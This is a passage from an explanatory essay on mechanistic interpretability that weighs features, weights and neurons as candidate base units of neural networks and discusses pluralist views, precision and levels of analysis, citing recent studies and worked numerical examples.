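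To show that features are real, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that Hilary Putnam made about science. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true and the things they describe existed. Satellite navigation, for instance, relies on the theory of relativity and would be hard to explain if the theory were far from true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to the network, whose success on new data would be a miracle if its representations did not correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not close to the ur-explanation.

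The first step is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that features are base units. A network that reliably recognises cars must keep track of them somehow, so it has representations of cars. It might represent them with one direction, several overlapping directions, or activity that doesn't divide neatly into units. The claim about base units concerns the vehicles that carry this content, and the network's success is evidence only about the content itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are not committed to any particular account of how networks represent features, including the one built into sparse autoencoders.

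The strength of the second step depends on how impressive the explanation's success is. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest, some method can extract information about the feature from the activations. At the highest, an account in terms of features correctly predicts what would happen in cases that weren't used to build it. Success at the highest level would be a miracle if the account were false, but much of the published evidence is weaker. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Good scores on those tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

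Some explanations do much better, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They acknowledge that other explanations match less well at each layer, and that replacing part of the model with them noticeably changes its performance. So their argument supports a few detailed explanations of small networks well, but gives much less support to features in general.

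### Is the ur-explanation unique?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a network's ur-explanation is unique, which must be true if features are to be canonical. They refer readers to the no-miracles argument for this, but that argument includes uniqueness among its conclusions without a step that leads to it. One could argue on their behalf that a network's activations on a given input are a matter of fact and a faithful explanation has to match them at every layer, so any two perfectly faithful explanations must agree with each other.

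Two explanations can both describe a layer's activations correctly and still disagree about its units. Suppose that a layer of two neurons has activations (3, 1). In one explanation, feature A has strength 3 along (1, 0) and feature B has strength 1 along (0, 1). In another, feature C has strength 2 along (1, 1) and feature D has strength 1 along (1, −1). Both give the activations exactly, since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). The same conversion works for every other input, so comparing the explanations with the activations can't favour either one.

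Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure in terms of compression, so they could prefer whichever explanation is shorter overall. This would often break the tie. For instance, if most inputs involve A alone or B alone, describing them with C and D takes twice as many features. But which description is shortest can depend on how much precision one wants, and they accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. They could say this applies only to the explanations people give, and that the ur-explanation is the same for everyone. They would then need a criterion for the ideal description of the activations, which their definition of faithfulness doesn't provide.

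*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which researchers proposed two incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performs an algorithmic task, and both explanations seemed valid. At least one must be wrong, so the case doesn't refute uniqueness. But it weakens the no-miracles argument, because a wrong explanation still looked successful enough to convince the researchers who proposed it.

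### From features to circuits

Researchers can use features as units without first showing that they are unique. For example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku added 36 and 59 by building an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder for this, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point without showing how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, again using a few latents from a long list. In their version, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Replacing all of these neurons with latents gives a substitute model that behaves roughly like Haiku.

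They then adapted the substitute to the prompt. Its predictions are never perfect, so at each layer they added the difference between the predicted and actual values as an "error node". They also fixed the attention patterns at their values in Haiku. These patterns determine which positions in the text each position draws information from. After these and a few similar adjustments, each latent's input is a sum in which every earlier latent contributes its strength multiplied by the strength of the connection.

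With invented numbers, suppose the latent for adding a 6 and a 9 has strength 4, and its connection to "the sum ends in 5" is 0.5. It then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If another latent contributes −0.4 and an error node 0.1, the total is 1.7. The researchers computed such contributions throughout the model, removed the nodes that had little effect on the answer, and grouped latents with similar roles. They then suppressed or strengthened some of these features in Haiku itself to see whether the output changed as they predicted from the graph. This last step is important because they did the rest of the analysis on the substitute.

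Tracing the graph back from the answer leads to the words of the prompt and to error nodes, which the graph doesn't explain. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another, which is the main question for some behaviours. It also doesn't explain how Haiku's neurons do what it attributes to a latent. The neurobiologists' account of the sodium channel is similar in this respect, but sodium channels are parts of the cell, whereas latents are parts of a second network that researchers trained to imitate Haiku. To find out whether a latent corresponds to anything in Haiku, researchers have to check Haiku's own activations.

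## The case that weights or neurons are the base units

Latents exist only because researchers trained a second network to produce them. The original network already contains weights and neurons, and some researchers prefer to explain it in terms of these. They argue that an explanation should refer to the parts that do the computing, because a learned substitute may misdescribe those parts.

The interpretability company Goodfire published three works along these lines in 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided the weights of a small language model into working parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that most neurons make sense as they are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested that claim on a larger model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

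Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder uses a different kind of function from the network it imitates, so it is hard to trace a latent back to particular weights. This makes it hard to edit the weights with predictable results, or to know whether an explanation will hold for text unlike the text researchers studied.

Substitutes lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Substitutes can also seem to find structure where there is none. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The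 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, say that sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. But they say the same of some causal analyses, which researchers also use on neurons and weights, so avoiding substitutes does not prevent this error.

### Dividing the weights into parts

A network's weights have no obvious division into working parts. Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that can each involve many weights and can share a weight with other parts. A weight of 3, for instance, might be split into 2 in one part and 1 in another.

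They start from the fact that a network stores its weights in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. They write each matrix W as a sum of simpler ones:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each term is a "rank-one" matrix, built from two lists of numbers, U_c and V_c. Given activations x, it outputs (V_c·x)U_c, which means it measures how strongly x points in the direction of V_c and writes that amount in the direction of U_c. A weight matrix can have more of these terms than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

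There are many ways to do this. Take a matrix that passes on two activations, a and b, unchanged. One division has a part that copies a and a part that copies b. In another, the first part writes (a + b)/2 in both places, and the second writes (a − b)/2 in the first place and −(a − b)/2 in the second. The results again add up to a and b. So the parts need to do more than add up to the right matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

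- *Faithful to the parameters*: the parts add up to the network's weights. A leftover component for each matrix makes up any difference.
- *Minimal*: as few parts as possible matter on any one input.
- *Mechanistically faithful*: the parts that matter are enough to produce the network's output, whichever of the other parts remain.
- *Simple*: each part does as little computation as possible.

We can use minimality to choose between the two divisions above. If only one of a and b is nonzero on any given input, the first division needs one part per input, while the second needs two.

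To find out which parts matter, Bushnaq and colleagues train another network to give each part a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A value of 1 means that removing even a little of the part would change the model's output, and 0 means that removing any amount of it would have no effect. They test these values by multiplying each part by a number between its causal importance and 1, then checking whether the output stays nearly the same. For example, a part with an importance of 0.3 can shrink to as little as 30% of its strength.

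The network's output should hardly change for any permitted combination of removals. If one part adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both makes no difference but removing either one does, so both count as important. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues try some at random and use an optimisation procedure to search for the ones that change the output most. They call this search adversarial, and it is the main difference from their earlier method.

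The simplicity requirement rules out treating the entire network as one part. Limiting parts to rank one helps, but a rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Training therefore also penalises parts that matter often. If a part has an importance of 1 at n positions in a batch of text and 0 elsewhere, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). For one part that matters at 8 positions, this expression gives 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4. For two parts that matter at 4 positions each, the combined value is 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6, so the penalty favours giving each job its own part.

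That penalty would also reward splitting one job into needlessly narrow ones, as larger sparse autoencoders can do with colours and shapes. The requirement about combinations is meant to prevent this. Suppose we add a third part to the decomposition of the matrix that copies a and b, specialised for inputs where a and b are equal. Given (1, 1), this part outputs (1, 1) on its own, so we might mark it as the only part that matters. But if we also keep the two copying parts and remove the leftover component, the output is (2, 2) instead of (1, 1), so the narrow part fails the test.

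### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the weights that convert tokens (words or word fragments) into activations and back, which make up more than half of the parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts for the remaining 24 matrices. Only about 10,000 of these ever mattered noticeably, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position.

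Many of the parts have a recognisable role. One part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only when the previous word is "it", "there" or something similar. It belongs to a matrix that helps determine which earlier words the model attends to. A part of another matrix responds to "it", and the two parts together detect phrases like "it is".

The parts can also span divisions in the network's design. An attention layer consists of several "heads", each with its own attention pattern, and researchers usually study the heads one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts that makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. When they removed one of the pair, attention to those tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. The components that engineers find convenient are therefore not always the ones that perform a computation.

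As a proof of concept, they also rewrote by hand the part of the model's algorithm involved in predicting emoticons, and the edit changed the model in a predictable way. They say this kind of practical result is hard to get from transcoders.

The decomposition is much less exact than the weights. The table gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The last column shows the percentage of its original training the model had completed when it first reached that loss.

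| Version of the model | Loss | Training equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So an explanation that includes only the important parts describes a noticeably worse model. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these results with a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. Their parts replaced nearly every matrix, which is more demanding than replacing one layer, but their model was far smaller.

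The adversarial tests are a more serious problem. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave a divergence of 67. The parts therefore do not fully meet the third requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness might not be desirable anyway. They may be right, but then somebody has to choose how much robustness is enough.

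They also compared the parts with transcoders by replacing all four layers of neurons. For a given number of active units, the parts increased the loss by less under all three ways of counting units. However, they had trained the parts to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both for the same goal, the parts no longer had a clear advantage, though they did perform better on goals other than the one used in training. The parts were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' latents, measured by how well a language model could spot the one example that did not belong.

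The best evidence for the parts concerns splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more latents, the number in use grew roughly in proportion, but when they varied the maximum number of parts eightfold, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use every time. This suggests that something in the network limits the number of parts, though it doesn't show that each run found the same ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts meeting all four requirements would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. They also assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The experiment gives that assumption some support, since most parts were unimportant at most positions, but the method was designed to find parts of that kind.

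Researchers also have to find these parts through training, and the result depends on how they balance five terms in the objective. One advantage over latents is that the parts are pieces of the network's own weights, so removing one changes the network itself rather than an imitation of it.

### The return to neurons

Researchers can identify neurons without using a second network. *Zoom In* cited neurons with several unrelated meanings as a reason to look for features elsewhere. Cammarata, who helped write the paper, now believes that he and his colleagues misread the evidence.

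Part of the new evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that *Zoom In* studied. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept its size and training data the same but retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, developed since, that help deep layers learn. He now counts 99–100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks overlap unrelated features when they run out of neurons, those neurons should instead have been the most confusing.

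Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known examples. *Zoom In* described a network that seemed to store information about cars across a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover, but he now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Newsroom America (2026), a news site summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he now thinks a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

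He thinks most neurons in language models with apparently unrelated meanings got them by growing from one meaning to a nearby one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined two things at random.

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can output positive or negative values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

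Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the neurons in each of its layers belong to groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each token. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. So for most tokens, the model's performance depends mainly on a small fraction of its neurons, those with the strongest activations.

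Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" easily separates passages about Denver from random ones, but it might do badly on passages about Utah. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with these predictions undid 73% of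 the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Models also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong.

### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends partly on the cutoff below which researchers ignore activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so the cutoff determines whether it seems to have one function or several related ones. When he considers only strong activations, his estimate of the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though from small samples. The figure also depends on the tools used to interpret neurons. One tool used only the preceding text, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron often fires when the next word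 will be "boat".

The figure also depends on what counts as one thing. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could be one job or two. He thinks the exact number matters little, and that the reason several things share a neuron matters more. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because with enough ingenuity one can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. The explanation of the "do it yourself" neuron is better than such a connection because it describes how the neuron changed during training, which others can check.

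Researchers outside Goodfire have found a way to rely less on such judgements. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

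They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. This supports neurons as readable components, but explaining how a model recalls a fact takes a group of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained to do so, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

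### Objections to the neuron results

The most detailed criticism is about scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, or "dense", models. This makes it harder to explain a large model's answer by listing the neurons that produced it. It isn't strong evidence against neurons as units, though, because a larger model may do more with each token.

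inneratom-ai also points out that the figure of 92.2% leaves out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not touch. Counting those neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, and not 7.8%. Part of the tidiness may also come from the router. If it sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, the neurons there will look selective because they rarely see anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and says that its router depends much less on what the token is.

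testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results are only as general as the texts behind them. Researchers want to understand networks partly so that they can anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This seems right. A neuron could have one job in ordinary text and another in a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and only the second might matter for safety.

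Other critics think the claims go too far. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That could be true even if 90% of neurons have a clear job, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

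Goodfire's own researchers had been less optimistic about neurons a few months earlier. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that neurons, attention heads and layers "don't always map to individual, interpretable computations". This is compatible with the later claim that most neurons do, but the two approaches can give different results for the same weights. A neuron's input weights form one row of a matrix, and a matrix with only one nonzero row is rank-one. Bushnaq and colleagues' method could therefore have found the neurons if they were the parts that best met its requirements.

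In at least one layer, it seems to have found something else. The second layer of their model has 3,072 neurons. If we subtract the parts they report for attention from the layer's total, about 460 remain for the neurons' input and output weights together. Unless most of these neurons hardly matter, the parts cannot match them one to one. The requirement of minimality may explain some of the difference, because it favours one part that feeds fifty neurons over fifty separate parts when those neurons respond to the same direction. The later studies also concern much larger models, so both accounts could be right about the models they describe.

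### Different weights, same function

A network's weights determine everything it computes, but networks with different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if this is positive and zero otherwise. If its input weights are 1 and 2 and the next layer multiplies its output by 0.4, then doubling the input weights to 2 and 4 and halving the output weight to 0.2 leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged.

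| Inputs | Original sum | Original contribution | New sum | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 5 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 10 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| −3, 1 | −1 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 | −2 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 |

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the neuron's contribution on any input. Each neuron can be rescaled by a different number, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same outputs. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change the outputs either.

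Llama's neurons have a similar freedom in their weights. Each neuron contributes s(g·h) × (u·h) × d, so doubling u and halving d leaves the contribution unchanged. Reversing the signs of both u and d also leaves it unchanged, but turns the neuron's positive activations into negative ones and vice versa, so the choice of which pole to call positive is arbitrary.

The value of a single weight is therefore a poor candidate for a base unit, because it has no significance apart from the weights it works with. In Woodward's terms, once we know how a neuron's contribution depends on its inputs, the exact split between input and output weights is irrelevant to what the network does. Larger units stay the same when that split changes. A rescaled neuron still responds to the same inputs and has the same effect. The parts in a parameter decomposition also stay the same if we double U and halve V, and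 Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this when comparing how active different parts are.

Another advantage of neurons is that the network applies ReLU to each one separately. In this respect, neurons are built into how the layer computes in a way that other directions are not. A layer's activations alone don't determine whether to describe them by neurons or by other directions, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the result of ReLU depends on which it is applied to. Suppose the weighted sums are 1 and −1. Applying ReLU to each neuron, as the network does, gives (1, 0). Along the other two directions, the same sums have strengths 0 and 1. Neither is negative, so applying ReLU to those strengths would leave (1, −1).

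This is perhaps the best argument for neurons as base units, but it applies only to one step. The next layer takes weighted sums of many neurons, so it may respond to a combination of neurons rather than to any single one. The matrices in attention layers have no neurons of this kind.

A network's behaviour also doesn't determine how many neurons it has. We could replace the neuron above with two copies, each with an output weight of 0.2, without changing the network's behaviour. Someone who thinks neurons are the base units can reply that the question is about the mechanism inside a particular network. Two watches can keep the same time with different gears, but the gears are still part of each watch's mechanism. This is a good reply, but it makes neurons basic to one network's way of computing a function, and another network might compute the same function with different units.

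Neurons also have parts, such as the separate lists of input weights in Llama's neurons. These parts explain how a neuron works, but neurons can still be the right place to stop when explaining a model's answer.

### Arithmetic and hardware

If explanations should refer to whatever does the computing, it is unclear why they should stop at weights rather than go down to transistors, which do the computing in a more literal sense.

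Chips approximate arithmetic on real numbers by using floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and rounding the results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number after 256 is 258. If a chip rounds to this format after every addition, 256 + 1 gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. Chips often keep more digits while adding, which makes such errors smaller, but the order can still affect the result.

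The weights determine the output exactly only if we also specify the arithmetic. Because of rounding, the same weights can give slightly different activations on two machines, or on one machine that adds in a different order. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two possible next words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards. An explanation of that choice would then have to include the rounding.

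Rounding also limits the symmetry of the ReLU neuron. Computers store numbers in binary, so doubling one weight and halving another is exact unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. Tripling one and dividing the other by three is usually inexact because the results have to be rounded. Two mathematically identical networks may therefore produce slightly different outputs.

Circuits perform the network's arithmetic, and electrical charges store its weights. Both depend on the physics of semiconductors, which may or may not have a lowest level. Weights are therefore not absolutely fundamental, even though nothing lies below them in the network as a mathematical object.

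Researchers who stop at the weights have a good reason not to go down to the hardware, because apart from rounding, the choice of chip doesn't change the network's output. But the same reasoning also allows an explanation to stop at the neurons, if the exact weights make no further difference once we know what a group of neurons does.

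## The case that a neural network has no single right decomposition

Researchers disagree about whether a network's base units are features, weights or neurons, but most assume that it has base units. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition" and reject it. They see it in phrases such as "ground truth" features and "carving neural networks at their joints". They think the assumption is unexamined and affects which results researchers regard as problems.

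### Why no level is privileged

Williams and colleagues, like the mechanist philosophers, think of mechanisms as nested. They conclude that no single level is the mechanistic one, and that lower-level parts are no more real than higher-level ones. If they are right, explanations of a network in terms of layers, neurons or features can all be mechanistic.

Which level matters most then depends on the researcher's goal. Controlling a model's outputs may require a different decomposition from understanding how it generalises. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their view is a form of explanatory pluralism, which holds that science often needs several models that divide a system in different, overlapping ways.

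*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses a good example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Pointing out that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. This explanation works whether or not neurons are the base units.

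Kästner and Crook say that how opaque a system is depends on what someone already knows and wants to know. But they argue that safety requires an account of how the whole system is organised, because nobody can test every input. So choosing a decomposition to suit the purpose doesn't always make the work easier.

### Dmitry's koan

Even with a fixed purpose, researchers have to decide how exact an explanation should be. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob (2025) claims that researchers can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision".

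At one extreme, we could explain a language model by counting which words tend to follow the previous two or three. Vaintrob says these counts account for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. But they predict text worse than GPT-1, a much older and smaller model. At the other extreme, an explanation would include every accident of training, such as the effects of the random starting weights.

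A natural stopping point between these extremes is hard to find. Explaining everything that improves the model's predictions would be hopeless, because networks can memorise individual training examples and each one would need explaining. Counting only what helps on new text doesn't fully solve this, because a passage of obscure fiction that fans quote on a few dozen websites will probably appear in both the training text and the test text.

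To see how the choice of precision affects the explanation, take the Llama model that got 98% of 10,000 sums right. Suppose that 120 of its 200 mistakes follow a rule about carrying and the other 80 follow no pattern. Listing one of those 80 takes about 13.3 bits to identify the sum and 7.6 bits to give the model's answer, assuming the answer is between 0 and 198. The rule lengths below are also invented.

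| Explanation | Length in bits | Share of answers it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model always answers 99 | 10 | about 99% |
| It adds | 50 | 2% |
| It adds, except where the carrying rule applies | 150 | 0.8% |
| The same, plus a list of the other 80 mistakes | about 1,820 | 0% |

As the explanations get longer, their error falls steeply and then levels off. The second explanation is 40 bits longer than the first and reduces error by about 97 percentage points. The last step adds about 1,670 bits and reduces error by only 0.8 percentage points. For someone who tolerates 5% error, the best choice is "it adds", the shortest explanation within that limit. At a tolerance of 1%, the best choice includes the carrying rule, and at zero it includes the whole list.

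This supports the koan, but it also limits how much depends on the researcher. Of these four explanations, "it adds" is the best choice for any tolerance from 2% to almost 99%. When a curve has a sharp bend like this, people with very different standards will choose the same explanation. Once we fix a language for writing explanations, the position of the bends is a fact about the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add to the koan that we have to choose how to measure precision. Suppose one partial account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds covers only the features for the sum's rough size, and another covers only those for its last digit. The rough-size account is more precise if we measure the average distance from Haiku's answer, and the last-digit account is more precise if we measure how often the last digit matches.

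Vaintrob proposes varying the precision deliberately. A procedure that combines training steps with random noise would start from the trained weights and look for nearby weights with a somewhat higher loss. This should remove memorised details first, because storing them takes a lot of information for little benefit. Researchers could then repeat an experiment on these degraded models and report the precision at which their explanation holds. Vaintrob accepts that loss may not be the best measure.

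### The interpreter's concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the koan follows from the broader point that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Roughly steering a model may require a less precise explanation than guaranteeing its safety. A comment on Sharkey's *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda for interpretability, suggests that detecting when a model's deception circuits are active might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while other uses might require understanding nearly all of it.

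The best explanation also depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with, and even methods that seem purely data-driven involve assumptions. For example, some sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses such an autoencoder assumes that latents are rarely both weak and important.

This is consistent with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each network has a single ur-explanation if the ur-explanation is the computation the network performs, which people can describe differently for different purposes. A full record of that computation is always available, but they say it is usually not a good explanation. If the ur-explanation is instead a compressed account, it isn't unique until somebody chooses how precise it must be. The claim of uniqueness is therefore secure only if the ur-explanation is the computation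 itself, and a pluralist can accept that. Explanations can then still be wrong about what the network does, even though there is no uniquely correct way to divide it up.

### Studying several levels at once

Some researchers want to borrow methods from neuroscience and cognitive science, where researchers have long studied the same system at several levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's three levels. At the top level, the analysis starts from the fact that training rewards a language model for predicting text. This suggests that models will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. Researchers predicted this kind of error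 without examining any of the network's units.

Behaviour can also provide evidence about the algorithm. Ku and colleagues report that models trained on both images and text sometimes combine the features of different objects, much as a person shown a red square and a blue circle might remember a red circle. These errors are more common when the objects share more features. This suggests that the models represent properties such as colour and shape separately and process several objects at once.

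Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, show how levels can constrain one another, using the example of recalling that Paris is the capital of France. They add a level for the basic operations that an algorithm uses:

- *Task*: given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), return the matching attribute (Paris).
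- *Algorithm*: raise the scores of words associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then choose the word with the highest total.
- *Basic operations*: look up associations in a memory made of pairs of vectors, in which one vector detects a pattern and the other supplies related information.
- *Implementation*: carry out these lookups in particular layers of neurons or attention heads.

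Suppose "Paris" scores 3 for France and 2 for capitals, "Rome" scores 0 and 2, and "Burgundy" scores 3 and 0, so Paris wins with a total of 5. Researchers can use the proposed algorithm to work out what to look for in the weights. If one layer does the lookup for France, it should contain vectors that respond to "France", each paired with a vector that raises the scores of words associated with France. If researchers don't find such pairs, they have to revise the algorithm or look elsewhere in the network. The lower levels also constrain the higher ones, because a network's architecture limits which tasks and operations it can perform.

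Vilas and colleagues think skipping levels leads to mistakes. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that knowing the location didn't reliably show where to edit a fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest this may be because nobody had worked out the steps those layers carry out. They also point to large brain-mapping projects, which critics say "overpromised and underdelivered" because a detailed map of the brain's connections did not by itself reveal how the brain thinks.

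*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis that researchers can test against neighbouring levels. For example, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to the task, so an account based only on those neurons would have missed some of the information. Conversely, researchers who find a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough to explain the behaviour.

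Some interpretability researchers give lower levels a special role. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series from Anthropic, describes low-level work as a foundation for checking higher-level claims and translating between abstractions. This is compatible with pluralism about explanation, because a level can be especially useful for checking claims without being the best level for explaining a behaviour.

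### Excuses and lucky guesses

Pluralism can sound like an excuse for failed methods. When sparse autoencoders of different sizes produce different lists of latents, a pluralist can say there was never one true list to find. Someone who says this only after seeing the results could defend almost any method in the same way.

But some failures count against a method even for a pluralist. If autoencoders with nearly random directions do as well as fully trained ones on a test, either training added little or the test can't detect what it added. To avoid making excuses, pluralists should choose the purpose, the measure of error and the tolerance before they see the results. Vilas and colleagues recommend "severe" tests, which a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were wrong. One way to check that a test is severe is to try it on a system whose design is known.

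A useful account can also be wrong, like Haiku's explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the 1. Williams and colleagues partly answer this problem by also requiring an account to support interventions. If Haiku's explanation were true, disrupting the step that carries the 1 should change its answer in a predictable way.

Even success with interventions can be luck if researchers try enough accounts. Suppose a worthless account has a 50% chance of correctly predicting whether an intervention will raise or lower the probability of an answer. Its chance of getting ten out of ten right is only 1 in 1,024. But if researchers test 1,000 such accounts and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. That account would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten new interventions right too. So usefulness is good evidence of truth when an account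 succeeds on tests that nobody used to select it, although a rival that makes the same predictions would also pass them.

### Many levels or many rivals

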